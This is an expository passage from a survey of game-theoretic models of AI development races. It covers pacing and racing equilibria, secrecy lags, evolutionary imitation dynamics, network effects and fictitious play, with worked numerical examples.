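If both race forever, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard may rise as the firms leave safety behind. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the changing hazard in one number, the effective hazard, written h here. It is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the real, changing one. The value of racing is then 1/(r − (α − β) + h). Comparing the two expressions, pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

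h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Below this cutoff, permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium under any of the concepts considered here. A firm that races from a tie can guarantee itself at least the value of a joint race, whatever its rival does. No rival can overtake it, so it sets the frontier and faces the same hazard as in a joint race. Its rival is also no more capable than it would be in that race. If racing is worth more than pacing, either firm will therefore abandon pacing.

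The second cutoff concerns a rival that always races. Consider a firm on the safety threshold with a lead over such a rival. If it paces, its own capability grows at speed g and its rival's at speed 1, so its profits grow at rate gα − β while the lead lasts. At that rate its future would be worth 1/(r + β − gα). Racing is at least as good when

h ≤ (1 − g)α.

Both cutoffs measure what a firm gives up by slowing from speed 1 to speed g. If its rival slows down too, the firm loses profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If its rival doesn't, the firm loses (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress still hurts it just as much. When the effective hazard is between these two numbers, each firm is willing to slow down with its rival but not alone, so the stag hunt arises again in a game where both firms can see and respond to everything.

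Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing at every position is a Markov perfect equilibrium at or below the upper cutoff. What they call the pacing profile is also a Markov perfect equilibrium at or above the lower cutoff. In this profile, a firm that is behind always races. A leader chooses how far to get ahead of safety before pausing to let safety or its rival catch up, though from some positions it never pauses. Tied firms pace if they are on the threshold and pause if they are moderately above it. If they are too far above it, they race because the benefit of safety wouldn't justify the wait. The profile therefore doesn't guarantee safety from every starting point.

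Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing in this model. Faster safety progress does so mainly because a firm then gives up less growth by pacing, but it can't remove the racing equilibrium by itself. When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above safety, some levels of risk still support racing even as the speed of safety progress, g, approaches the firms' own top speed.

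### The cost of slowing down alone

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples sets α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, with a hazard that rises steadily above the threshold and an effective value of 0.9. This value lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so both racing and pacing are equilibria. If the firms start tied at the threshold, each gets 1/2.5 = 0.4 when both pace and 1/2.9 ≈ 0.3448 when both race.

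The example begins with one firm on the safety threshold at a capability of 0.20 and the other behind it at 0.10. If the leader paces and the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the leader collects profits worth (1/3)(1 − e^−0.6) = 0.150, again per unit of its initial profits. Later payoffs are multiplied by e^−0.6 = 0.549.

If both firms then pace, slowing down is worth 0.150 + 0.549 × 0.4 = 0.370 to the leader. If the follower keeps racing and the leader has to resume, the leader gains a short period of safety but loses its lead. Slowing down is then worth only 0.150 + 0.549 × 0.3448 = 0.3396, less than the 0.3448 from racing from the start.

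A leader that slows down loses about 1.5 percent if its rival keeps racing, and gains about 7 percent if its rival also slows down after catching up. It would therefore slow down if it thought there was at least a 17 percent chance that its rival would do the same. In the racing equilibrium it puts that chance at zero, and its rival's behaviour gives it no reason to think otherwise.

### Whether Markov players can punish

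A common objection to Markov perfect equilibrium doesn't apply to Fudenberg and Koh's race. The objection is that the concept is biased towards racing because players who ignore history can't punish a defector, which is true of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose both firms are pacing and one speeds up. It moves ahead, and the capability gap is part of the state. Under the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races, so the other firm responds immediately without having to remember who defected. If the defector keeps racing, its rival does too, and the defector gets the racing value. At or above the lower cutoff, this is no better than the value of pacing.

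A grim trigger works in almost the same way. Both firms pace until either deviates, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh study grim triggers for a wider class of profit functions, with a hazard that never exceeds (1 − g)α. They prove that permanent pacing is possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when each firm values it at least as much as mutual racing at every point on the path. For the exponential profits used above, this reduces to h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), the same condition as for the Markov profile. In both cases, a firm considering defection compares pacing with racing against a rival that reacts at once.

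After a defection, firms using the grim trigger never return to pacing, even if the defector stops, whereas Markov firms can return to it once they are level and safety has caught up. But Markov firms can't punish cheating that no longer shows in any firm's capability, and when two firms are tied above the threshold, Markov firms must respond the same way whether one of the two cheated or both did. The objection is therefore sound when a defection leaves no trace in the state, and the model's author decides what the state includes.

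### The same race under three equilibrium concepts

Applying Nash, Markov perfect and subgame-perfect equilibrium to the same race separates the effect of the equilibrium concept from the effect of the payoffs. The table gives the results for two firms that start level on the safety threshold.

| Effective hazard | Nash | Markov perfect | Subgame-perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, never permanent pacing | Racing, never permanent pacing | Racing, never permanent pacing; racing is the only outcome if firms discount enough |
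| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing | Racing or pacing | Racing, pacing and, if firms are patient, profitable turn-taking |
| Above (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing | Pacing, but not racing at every position | Pacing, but not racing at every position |

The concepts agree about when pacing is possible but differ about racing when the hazard is high. If one firm will race whatever happens, the other can't reduce the danger by falling behind, because the racing firm sets the frontier. It may as well race too, so joint racing from a tie is a Nash equilibrium however high the hazard is. But this equilibrium has each firm planning to race even if it is ahead. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold would rather slow down for a while, so requiring strategies to be optimal at every position rules out this plan. One-shot reasoning would miss this because that position never arises when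 both firms race.

Fudenberg and Koh show that, at low hazards, permanent joint racing is the only subgame-perfect outcome from a tie on the threshold if r + h is greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β). Allowing non-Markov strategies therefore does not make cooperation possible in this case. Each firm can secure the racing value for itself, so any equilibrium must give the two firms a combined value of at least twice that amount. Under this condition, no other path of development produces that much.

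The condition is needed because two unequal firms can eventually earn more in total than two equal ones. Patient firms might then do well by letting one pull far ahead and compensating the other later. With α = 2 and β = 1, the condition requires r + h to be above 5. At the example's discount rate of 3, it fails for every hazard below the lower cutoff. For those values, the proof rules out permanent pacing but does not show that the firms must race.

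Between the cutoffs, patient firms can both earn more than they would by pacing. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the safety threshold, and the discount rate r plus that hazard is less than α, Fudenberg and Koh construct a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which one firm races while the other waits, and then they swap. Any deviation triggers permanent racing. For example, when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, a discount rate of 1.2 and a hazard of 0.6 would satisfy the conditions. The firms earn more by crossing the safety threshold, which pacing firms never do. Allowing strategies to depend on history can therefore help firms cooperate in a way that makes everyone else less safe.

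Fudenberg and Koh also calculate an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date, which holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium when r > α and g > 1/2. A firm can always guarantee itself a minimum value by pausing, in part because its rival also wants to avoid a disaster. A sufficiently dangerous path can't give both firms that minimum, so it can't occur in equilibrium.

In continuous time, some strategies don't determine what happens. For example, if two firms plan to race except when they are exactly on the threshold, they might stop there or pass straight through. Fudenberg and Koh allow every path consistent with the speeds prescribed at or very near the current position, and assume that each firm values a set of strategies by the best such path. This is a choice of method that solving the game in discrete rounds would not require.

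### When rivals find out late

The analysis so far assumes that a firm immediately sees its rival speed up. In practice, AI companies develop models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a version in which a model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag L. A firm that stops pacing can race unobserved for L units of time. When its rival finds out and starts to race, the firm has a lead of (1 − g)L that the rival can't remove.

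They solve this version for Nash equilibrium, and the results depend on the same two cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, pacing is not a Nash equilibrium for any lag, so it can't be subgame-perfect either, since every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing is a Nash equilibrium for any lag. Between the two, if the hazard always stays below (1 − g)α, pacing is a Nash equilibrium only up to some maximum lag.

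That maximum is easy to calculate when the hazard is constant above the threshold. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 1/2 and a hazard of 0.9, secretly racing is worth

1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9)e^(−2.4L).

With no lag this is 0.3448, the value of joint racing. It reaches 0.4, the value of pacing, when L is about 0.61. That is a long time for these firms, which at this discount rate value profits 0.61 units away at only 16 percent of immediate profits. With a hazard of 0.6, however, pacing is only just worthwhile, and the longest lag it can survive falls to about 0.09, which leaves little room for secrecy.

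Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps to an evaluator based inside the company. The assumption that a model is harmless until its release matters here, because any danger from AI agents that companies use internally would begin before the lag was over. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has published an assessment of these risks.

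### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a different race, in which two firms develop at full speed until they decide to stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. In the August 2026 revision, they justify the no-restart assumption by the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure. The danger comes from advancing the frontier, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

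If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, backward induction limits how far the race can go. A firm whose rival has stopped can raise its profits by some percentage with each further advance, but each advance also exposes all its future profits to the hazard. The firm stops when the hazard outweighs the gain. At the point where this becomes true for a firm level with its stopped rival, either firm can end the race by stopping, because the other will see this and stop too. Both prefer to end it there, so no subgame-perfect equilibrium takes the frontier past that point.

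The frontier also always advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it. In an example where two firms divide a growing prize according to their relative capability, this minimum is about 1.9 units of capability and the maximum is about 3.5 under one set of illustrative values.

Racing forever is therefore impossible whenever that maximum is finite, whereas in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* it can be an equilibrium even with perfect observation. Both papers use subgame-perfect reasoning, and the difference comes from the rules of the race. Permanence is an important part of that difference because a firm that stops for good makes a commitment its rival can see. Fudenberg and Koh note that the limit no longer applies if firms can resume. Threats to start again could then sustain a longer race or an earlier stop.

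The limit also depends on the danger ending with the race. If advanced technology left a permanent background risk, firms would respond to how fast that risk was growing. A severe but constant risk wouldn't stop them, and firms already living with a severe risk would have less to lose by continuing.

Delays in learning that a rival has stopped weaken the limit. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a constant hazard of 1, a discount rate of 0.1, and profits that rise at rate 0.5 with a firm's own progress and fall at rate 0.25 with its rival's. If the news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, in some equilibria both firms stop, but in another neither ever does and disaster is certain. With faster news, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium. Even then, each firm would prefer to stop second, and the resulting war of attrition takes the frontier past the limit.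 With fast enough news, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

Doubts about the rival do more damage. Suppose each firm believes that the other may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. With the same values and an average delay of 2 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster if a firm thinks its rival has less than about a 9 percent chance of being rational. Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may either stop at once or race forever. Well above 17 percent, two rational firms will probably avoid racing forever in any equilibrium. At 50 percent, the chance that they race forever is at most about 4 percent. These figures come from illustrative parameters, but the low-trust result, unlike most results about races, doesn't require a forecaster to choose between equilibria.

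When trust is low, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make the outcome worse. If trust is about 8 percent and the average delay is more than 2.3 units, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop together. If the delay is between roughly 0.6 and 2.3 units, that equilibrium disappears and every remaining one ends in disaster, because a firm loses little by racing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. If the delay is less than roughly 0.6 units, a firm has enough reason to stop first, because it knows that a rational rival will soon find out and follow.

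## Replicator dynamics and imitation in finite populations

When p is between 0.515 and 0.921 in the worked game, mutual safety and mutual unsafety are both equilibria, and one-shot Nash analysis doesn't indicate which to expect. Evolutionary game theory often does, because it models how strategies spread through a population. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced this approach to biology in the 1970s (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008, *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*), using payoffs to represent reproductive success. In race models, strategies spread through imitation instead of reproduction.

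### The replicator equation

Imagine a very large population of companies. A share x of them follow Always Safe, the rest follow Always Unsafe, and each company races against rivals picked at random. Let S be the average payoff of the safe companies, U that of the unsafe ones, and M the average over everyone. The replicator equation gives the rate at which the safe share changes:

dx/dt = x(S − M)

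The safe share grows when safe companies earn more than the average. With only two strategies, M = xS + (1 − x)U, so the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(S − U).

The payoff table of the worked game gives S = 59x + 5.4(1 − x) and U = (1 − p)(121.6x + 68(1 − x)). Subtracting one from the other leaves

S − U = 53.6px − (68(1 − p) − 5.4).

Safety therefore pays better the more common it already is. The two plans earn the same when the safe share is

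x* = (68(1 − p) − 5.4)/(53.6p).

This is a tipping point. When p = 0.6, x* is 0.68. If 60 percent of companies are safe at the start, a safe company expects a payoff of 37.6 and an unsafe one 40.1, so some safe companies switch. Their switching widens the gap, and the decline continues until no safe companies remain. If 75 percent are safe at the start, a safe company expects 45.6 and an unsafe one 43.3, and safety spreads to every company.

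| Maximum private risk p | Safe share needed for safety to spread | Outcome from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 68% | All unsafe |
| 0.7 | 40% | All safe |
| 0.8 | 19% | All safe |
| 0.9 | 3% | All safe |

As in the one-shot analysis, no share is large enough below p = 0.515, and any share is enough above 0.921. Each tipping share equals the probability that a company must assign to its rival being safe in order to choose safety under one-shot Nash. Here companies meet rivals at random, so the probability of meeting a safe one is x, which the population's history determines.

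The starting point then determines the outcome. At p = 0.6, an industry that starts with 65 percent safe companies ends up entirely unsafe, while one with the same payoffs that starts with 70 percent ends up entirely safe. The set of starting shares that lead to an outcome is its basin of attraction. The all-safe basin covers 32 percent of the possible starting shares at p = 0.6 and 81 percent at p = 0.8. These percentages are probabilities only if every starting share is equally likely, and the equation doesn't account for how the starting share arises.

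It also has no way to bring back a strategy that has died out. At p = 0.4, any company would gain by being unsafe, but a population of only safe companies stays safe because there is no unsafe company to imitate. A single unsafe company would be enough for others to start copying it.

### Copying with mistakes

Real industries are small enough for luck to matter. Finite-population models therefore specify who copies whom, step by step. In the version that most race models use, two members of a population of size Z meet at random, and one of them considers copying the other. It does so with probability

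1/(1 + exp(−β(other's payoff − own payoff))).

β is the selection intensity. The formula comes from statistical physics, and *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) compares the role of selection to that of temperature. At β = 0, the chance of copying the other company is 50 percent, whatever the two companies earn. If the other company earns 10 more, the chance is 52.5 percent at β = 0.01, 73 percent at β = 0.1 and almost 100 percent at β = 2. A company can also copy one that earns less, with a chance of 27 percent if the gap is 10 and β = 0.1.

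The effect of β depends on the payoffs it multiplies. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β, so an intensity that is weak in a game with a prize of 100 can be strong in one with a prize of 10,000.

Most models add mutation, meaning that with a small probability μ a member ignores everyone else and picks a strategy at random. Mutation can represent experimentation or error. Fernández Domingos and Han find that raising μ spreads the population more evenly over the available strategies. When β is above 1, their results hold over a wide range of mutation rates.

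Without mutation, one strategy eventually takes over, which is called fixation. If payoffs make no difference, a single newcomer takes over a population of Z with probability 1/Z, since every member is equally likely to be the one everyone ends up copying. When mutation is rare, the population is uniform almost all the time. Newcomers appear now and then and usually vanish, but occasionally one takes over. Antal and Scheuring show in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* that fixation is fast if at least one strategy is stable on its own, and slow if the stable state is a mixture.

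The prediction is the long-run distribution, or the share of time the population spends in each state. Unlike the replicator equation's prediction, it doesn't depend on where the population starts, because with mutation the population can reach every state from every other.

### Why rare mutation favours the risk-dominant plan

With two strategies and rare mutation, the population spends more time in whichever uniform state is harder to invade. One can identify that state without simulation.

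Suppose that j of the Z companies are safe. The chance that the next change removes a safe company, divided by the chance that it adds one, is exp(−β(S − U)), with S and U calculated for that mix. Multiplying these ratios for every mix from j = 1 to j = Z − 1 gives the probability that one unsafe company takes over a safe population, divided by the probability that one safe company takes over an unsafe population. Since multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, this final ratio depends on S and U only through the sum of S − U over all the mixes.

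Each mix has the same weight in that sum. In a large population, the average of S − U over all mixes is the advantage of Always Safe against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If this is positive, Always Safe is risk-dominant, and the population spends more of its time safe. Traulsen and Hauert equivalently define the risk-dominant strategy as the one with the larger basin of attraction, which means its tipping share is below one half.

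In the worked game, Always Safe earns (59 + 5.4)/2 = 32.2 against a rival equally likely to play either strategy. Always Unsafe earns 37.9 at p = 0.6 and 28.4 at p = 0.7, and the two strategies earn the same at p = 0.66. So for p between 0.515 and 0.66, mutual safety is a Nash equilibrium that imitation does not select.

The result is more lopsided when β is larger. In a population of 100 with β = 0.01, all the companies are safe about 0.2 percent of the time at p = 0.6 and 97 percent of the time at p = 0.7. With β = 0.001, the figures are 35 and 58 percent, so a forecaster could not be confident at either value of p.

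Stronger selection makes the long-run prediction more definite, but it can also make that outcome take too long to matter. At p = 0.7 and β = 0.01, a single safe company has about a 1 in 900 chance of taking over an unsafe population of 100, while a single unsafe company has about a 1 in 26,000 chance of taking over a safe one. Both are well below the 1 in 100 expected from chance alone, because either type does badly while it is rare. At β = 0.1, the safe company's chance falls to about 1 in 400 trillion. Over an infinite time, the population would still be safe nearly always, but an unsafe industry would stay unsafe for longer than any AI race could last. Over a realistic period, the replicator equation is the better guide because its outcome depends on the starting point.

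### Han and colleagues' three regions

Han and colleagues apply this process to a population of 100 developers that race in pairs. Each developer is always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe. In their main example of a close race, an unsafe developer moves at speed s = 1.5, each round brings a benefit of 4, safety costs 1 a round, and the prize is 10,000 after 100 steps. An unsafe developer has a 50 percent chance each round of being found out and losing that round's benefit, but this matters little when the prize is so large.

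They measure success as the average payoff per round, so a developer that finishes in two thirds of the time earns the prize at 1.5 times the rate. When the prize is large enough for the round payoffs to be negligible, the four payoffs simplify. Their unit is the prize divided by the number of rounds that a safe developer needs, and p is again the chance that an always-unsafe winner loses everything.

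| Strategy | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Always Unsafe** | s(1 − p) | s(1 − p)/2 |

Mutual safety pays more than mutual unsafety when 1/2 is greater than s(1 − p)/2, so when p is above 1 − 1/s. Always Safe is risk-dominant when 1/2 + 0 is greater than s(1 − p) + s(1 − p)/2, so when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). Han and colleagues use these two cutoffs to divide races into three regions:

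- In the **innovation zone**, where p is below 1 − 1/s, developers do better when all are unsafe, and imitation leads them there.
- In the **dilemma zone**, where p is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), they would do better if all were safe, but imitation makes them unsafe.
- In the **compliance zone**, where p is above 1 − 1/(3s), they do better when all are safe, and imitation leads them there.

For s = 1.5, the dilemma zone covers risks from 0.333 to 0.778, the intermediate range in which Han and colleagues favour regulation. The conditionally safe strategy does not change either cutoff, because a developer that starts safe against an unsafe rival loses the prize anyway.

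Han and colleagues give only these two cutoffs, but a third follows from the same table. A developer facing a safe rival gains nothing by becoming unsafe if 1/2 is at least s(1 − p). Mutual safety is therefore already a Nash equilibrium when p is at least 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.667 for s = 1.5.

| Condition | Worked game | Han and colleagues' large-prize race | With s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual safety pays more than mutual unsafety | p > 0.132 | p > 1 − 1/s | p > 0.333 |
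| Mutual safety is a Nash equilibrium | p ≥ 0.515 | p ≥ 1 − 1/(2s) | p ≥ 0.667 |
| Imitation favours safety | p > 0.660 | p > 1 − 1/(3s) | p > 0.778 |

The extra cutoff divides the dilemma zone into two games. Up to 0.667, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and Nash equilibrium and imitation both predict unsafe work. Between 0.667 and 0.778, it is a stag hunt, in which safety is an equilibrium but imitation does not select it. The stag hunt makes up the top quarter of the dilemma zone for every value of s.

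The predictions of unsafe work in that top quarter and safe work in the compliance zone are both artifacts of the method, because one-shot Nash allows either outcome in both regions. Mutual unsafety is a Nash equilibrium at every p below 1, because an unsafe developer facing an unsafe rival gets s(1 − p)/2 and would get nothing by becoming safe. Imitation rules out the safe equilibrium in the top quarter, just below p = 0.778, and the unsafe equilibrium in the compliance zone above it.

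This affects what a regulator would have to do. At p = 0.5, any developer would gain by abandoning safety, so the pressure to comply must be permanent. At p = 0.7, no developer would gain by abandoning safety if all the others were safe, so a regulator might only need to get enough developers to adopt safety and then keep the number who experiment with abandoning it small. The replicator equation puts the tipping share at 82 percent for p = 0.7, so "enough" would be most of them.

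### Distant prizes, more teams and shared harm

The results change when the prize is remote. Han and colleagues also study a race of a million steps, in which developers care mainly about what they earn each round. If unsafe behaviour is never found out, developers earn more from mutual safety than from mutual unsafety only when p is above 0.5. Always Safe becomes risk-dominant against Always Unsafe at p = 0.636, but the conditionally safe strategy does so at only p = 0.25.

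Between 0.25 and 0.5, then, developers may work safely even though they would earn more if they all worked unsafely. Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking should be encouraged in such cases. But they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out anyone else an accident might hurt.

The low cutoff of 0.25 also depends on who bears the risk of a setback. A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe one copies it from the second round and so works unsafely for almost the whole race, but the payoff table assigns the risk only to its rival. When Han and colleagues make harm fully shared, the cutoff rises to 0.5, where mutual safety starts to give the higher payoff, and individual and collective interests no longer conflict. The copying rule stays the same, so this change comes from the payoffs.

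In the close race, by contrast, sharing the harm moves neither cutoff. In the large-prize table, a safe developer that loses to an unsafe one gets close to zero anyway, so a disaster can barely lower its payoff. This reasoning would not apply to a catastrophe that took more from the loser than its stake in the race.

Han and colleagues extend the close race to N teams. The cutoff above which mutual safety has the higher payoff stays at 1 − 1/s, but imitation favours safety only above 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. With five teams and s = 1.5, this is 0.94. They explain that a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins. Part of the increase is again due to the method, because mutual safety is already a Nash equilibrium from 1 − 1/(N × s), or 0.867 for five teams. This cutoff depends on N because a single unsafe team takes the whole prize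 instead of 1/N of it.

For close races, the regions persist when the selection intensity varies from 0.001 to 0.1. Han and colleagues name other limits of the model. It assumes that unsafe work never lengthens the race, though such work could do so by damaging public trust, for example. It also assumes that developers reach the goal through a single race, though general AI might require them to combine the results of several.

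### Group size and chance

Safety norms often depend on more than two people. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) uses the same copying rule to study whether AI researchers will follow voluntary ethics guidelines. Its model does not include a race. A population of 100 researchers forms groups of 1 to 20, which might be laboratories or university departments. Each member starts with an endowment of 1 and either follows the guideline, at a cost c, or ignores it. If too few members follow it, then with probability r everyone in the group loses a fraction m of their endowment. The selection intensity is 5 and the mutation rate is 10 percent.

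LaCroix and Mohseni find that smaller groups, lower costs and a higher perceived risk favour cooperation. They prove the direction of each effect and also simulate it, and they describe the magnitude of the group-size effect as perhaps their most surprising result.

Members of larger groups have less reason to follow the guideline, because doing so protects a member only when the group would otherwise be exactly one person short. The only member of a group of one is always decisive in this way. Suppose that at least half of each group must follow the guideline, that half the population does, and that the expected loss from failure, r × m, is 0.5. In a group of 2, a member is decisive half the time, so following the guideline is worth a cost of up to 0.25. That limit falls to 0.19 in a group of 5, 0.12 in a group of 10 and 0.09 in a group of 20. A member of a very large group is almost never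 decisive and saves money by ignoring the guideline.

The population can settle into patterns that the worked game doesn't produce. A state in which everyone ignores the guideline tends to be stable because one cooperator usually can't rescue a group. A mix of cooperators and free-riders can also be stable. Once enough members of a group cooperate, another would make a sacrifice that changes little, so some people continue to free-ride.

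The mixture and the state in which nobody cooperates can both be stable in the same game, and chance then affects which one the population is in. With a mutation rate of 10 percent, new cooperators keep appearing, so a population in which nobody cooperates can leave that state. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore judge success by the long-run distribution, which gives the share of time the population spends in each state. In some of their cases the mixture is stable, yet the population spends most of its time with almost everyone ignoring the guideline, which a stability analysis alone would not show.

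They report that their conclusions hold for any positive selection intensity and any mutation rate short of complete randomness. This is true of the direction of selection at each mix of strategies. But the share of time spent in each state varies with both settings, as it does in the worked game, so a claim that cooperation will usually succeed is less robust than a claim that smaller groups help it.

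LaCroix and Mohseni recommend seeking agreement in small, decentralised groups instead of relying on universal principles. This follows only if a group's failure harms that group alone. That may be roughly true of a bad hiring algorithm in one laboratory. But if one laboratory's carelessness could harm everyone, the relevant group is everyone, and dividing the world into smaller units wouldn't make any member's choice more decisive. LaCroix and Mohseni present their results as tentative hypotheses that need to be combined with empirical evidence.

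### Networks and unequal players

In the models so far, every player has been equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts Han and colleagues' race on networks, where developers compete with and copy only their neighbours. Each developer is either always safe or always unsafe, and the selection intensity is 1.

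Cimpeanu and colleagues compare a fully mixed population of 100 developers, a square grid of 1,024 with four neighbours each, and scale-free networks of 1,000. In a scale-free network, most members have few links and a handful of hubs have very many. Members of these networks have four links on average, as on the grid. For the scale-free networks, they run 25 simulations on each of 10 networks of each type, for 10,000 generations.

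The grid makes almost no difference, but on scale-free networks, safe work in close races survives over a much wider part of the dilemma zone, especially when a developer's neighbours also tend to be neighbours of each other. Unsafe work still prevails when the risk is towards the lower end of the zone.

A developer's success is the sum of its payoffs from all its races, so a hub, which takes part in more races, earns more in total and attracts more imitators. In the large-prize table with s = 1.5 and p = 0.5, an unsafe hub's payoff from a safe neighbour falls from 0.75 to 0.375 once that neighbour copies it, while a safe hub's payoff from an unsafe neighbour rises from 0 to 0.5. A safe hub can therefore earn more than an unsafe one once their neighbours have copied them.

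Cimpeanu and colleagues then fix some of the best-connected developers as permanently safe. In close races, this greatly reduces unsafe work in the dilemma zone and has a smaller effect where unsafe work would be better for the developers as a group. When the prize is remote, a single permanently safe developer in the largest hub (0.1 percent of the population) makes everyone safe in most simulations, even when the developers would earn more by taking risks. The same intervention has very little effect in a fully mixed population.

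These results depend heavily on how developers judge success. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, the benefit of the scale-free network nearly vanishes, because hubs no longer look more successful just for competing more often. Whether the result applies to the AI industry therefore depends on whether companies copy the rival with the largest total revenue or the one with the most revenue per market. The model includes no evidence about which they do.

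Simulations that start from a mixed population provide a check on the long-run calculations. Each simulated developer starts with a random strategy, so about half begin safe. From an even split, safety spreads if its tipping share is below one half, which is also the condition for risk dominance. The simulations therefore agree with Han and colleagues' cutoff of 1 − 1/(3s) without relying on rare mutations. If 80 or 90 percent of developers began unsafe, safety would need a higher p to spread.

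### Whether AI labs are a population of imitators

Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, describes the model population's 100 members as development teams, such as AI companies and nations. One objection is that only a few companies or countries are near the front of the race, and that they plan ahead. Traulsen and Hauert themselves list the use of populations, instead of two or a few players, as one of the main differences between evolutionary and classical game theory.

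The number of players matters more than it may seem to. The condition for risk dominance assumes a large population. In a small one, a company is a noticeable part of its rivals' environment but never races against itself, so the average payoffs change. Applying the copying process to smaller populations in the worked game gives these cutoffs:

| Companies in the population | Imitation favours Always Safe when p is above |
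|---|---|
| 2 | 0.956 |
| 6 | 0.732 |
| 10 | 0.701 |
| 100 | 0.664 |
| Very many | 0.660 |

The difference between imitating a rival and maximising one's own payoff is clearest with two companies. When one is safe and the other unsafe, the safe company earns 5.4 and can compare itself only with its rival, which expects 121.6(1 − p). It is more likely to copy its rival than to be copied unless p is above 0.956, yet Safe is the dominant strategy from p = 0.921. Between those values, two imitators would tend towards Unsafe because they copy whoever is ahead, although each could see that Unsafe was worse by working out its own payoffs.

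Imitation also leaves out foresight. A company that understood the worked game at p = 0.6 could see that mutual safety pays more than twice as much as mutual unsafety. It might propose an agreement, or stay safe for a while at a loss in the hope that its rival would follow. An imitator can't do either because it reacts only to current payoffs, and a population of imitators drifts below the tipping share without anyone noticing. Later models by Han and others add sanctions and voluntary commitments as extra strategies or rules, but the players still spread them by copying.

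Defenders of these models reply that imitation represents social learning under uncertainty. Developers don't know the value of p or how much a given precaution slows development, so they can sensibly watch which rivals prosper and copy their practices. Traulsen and Hauert think it is unrealistic to expect even two people to reason endlessly about each other's reasoning, as full rationality requires. Cimpeanu and colleagues add that, with different values of β, the copying rule covers a range of behaviour that includes what people do in laboratory experiments.

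This is a fair answer to the complaint about foresight. Companies copy one another's release schedules and safety policies, and they may well do so without calculating an equilibrium. Imitation also explains why β need not be large, since a lab that can't tell how well its rivals are doing will sometimes copy the wrong one. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about numbers, because a researcher who reinterprets the 100 members as research teams or individual managers has to explain why their payoffs should be those of whole companies racing for one prize.

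Imitators in the models also have information that real companies lack. Developers in Han and colleagues' model, and companies in that of Fernández Domingos and Han, compare expected payoffs, which already include the chance of a setback. Real companies see actual results instead. If a setback is unlikely in any one race, most of the unsafe winners they observe will have avoided one, and unsafe work will look more profitable than it is. In the worked game at p = 0.7, a lone unsafe company has an expected payoff of 36.5, but the 30 percent that avoid a setback each end up with 121.6. Companies that copied only those survivors would see unsafe work earning more than safe work at every value of p below 1.

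## Fictitious play, and when learning reaches equilibrium

Unlike imitators, companies in fictitious play need to know their own payoff from each outcome, and they learn only what their rivals tend to do. George Brown proposed the method in 1951. Cloud, Wang and Kerr explain in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* that researchers still study it as a model of how people might reach a Nash equilibrium and as a basis for training game-playing software.

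A search for AI race models solved by fictitious play found none. The closest matches, by Han and colleagues, Cimpeanu and colleagues, and Fernández Domingos and Han, all use imitation. The worked game is small enough to solve by hand with fictitious play.

### The algorithm

Two companies play the same game many times. In each round, each company plays its best response to how often its rival chose each action in all earlier rounds.

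If x(t) is the list of frequencies with which a company has played each action after t rounds, and b(t) is its next choice, the new frequencies are

x(t + 1) = (t x(t) + b(t))/(t + 1).

Each new round counts for less than the one before, so beliefs change more and more slowly. With no history before the first round, each company starts with an imagined record. A record of 60 safe and 40 unsafe choices gives the same forecast as one of 6 and 4, but changing the forecast by the same amount takes ten times as much evidence.

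In the worked game, one round of fictitious play is a whole race in which each company follows either Always Safe or Always Unsafe. The table shows what happens at p = 0.6 when both companies start with the same record.

| Starting record | Race | Recorded share of safe play | Expected payoff of Safe | Expected payoff of Unsafe | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 safe, 4 unsafe | 1 | 60% | 37.6 | 40.1 | Unsafe |
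| | 2 | 55% | 34.6 | 38.9 | Unsafe |
| | 11 | 30% | 21.5 | 33.6 | Unsafe |
| 7 safe, 3 unsafe | 1 | 70% | 42.9 | 42.2 | Safe |
| | 2 | 73% | 44.4 | 42.8 | Safe |
| | 11 | 85% | 51.0 | 45.4 | Safe |

Each choice confirms the belief that led to it. Companies that start at 6 to 4 always play Unsafe, because each Unsafe choice makes them look less trustworthy to each other, while companies that start at 7 to 3 never play Unsafe.

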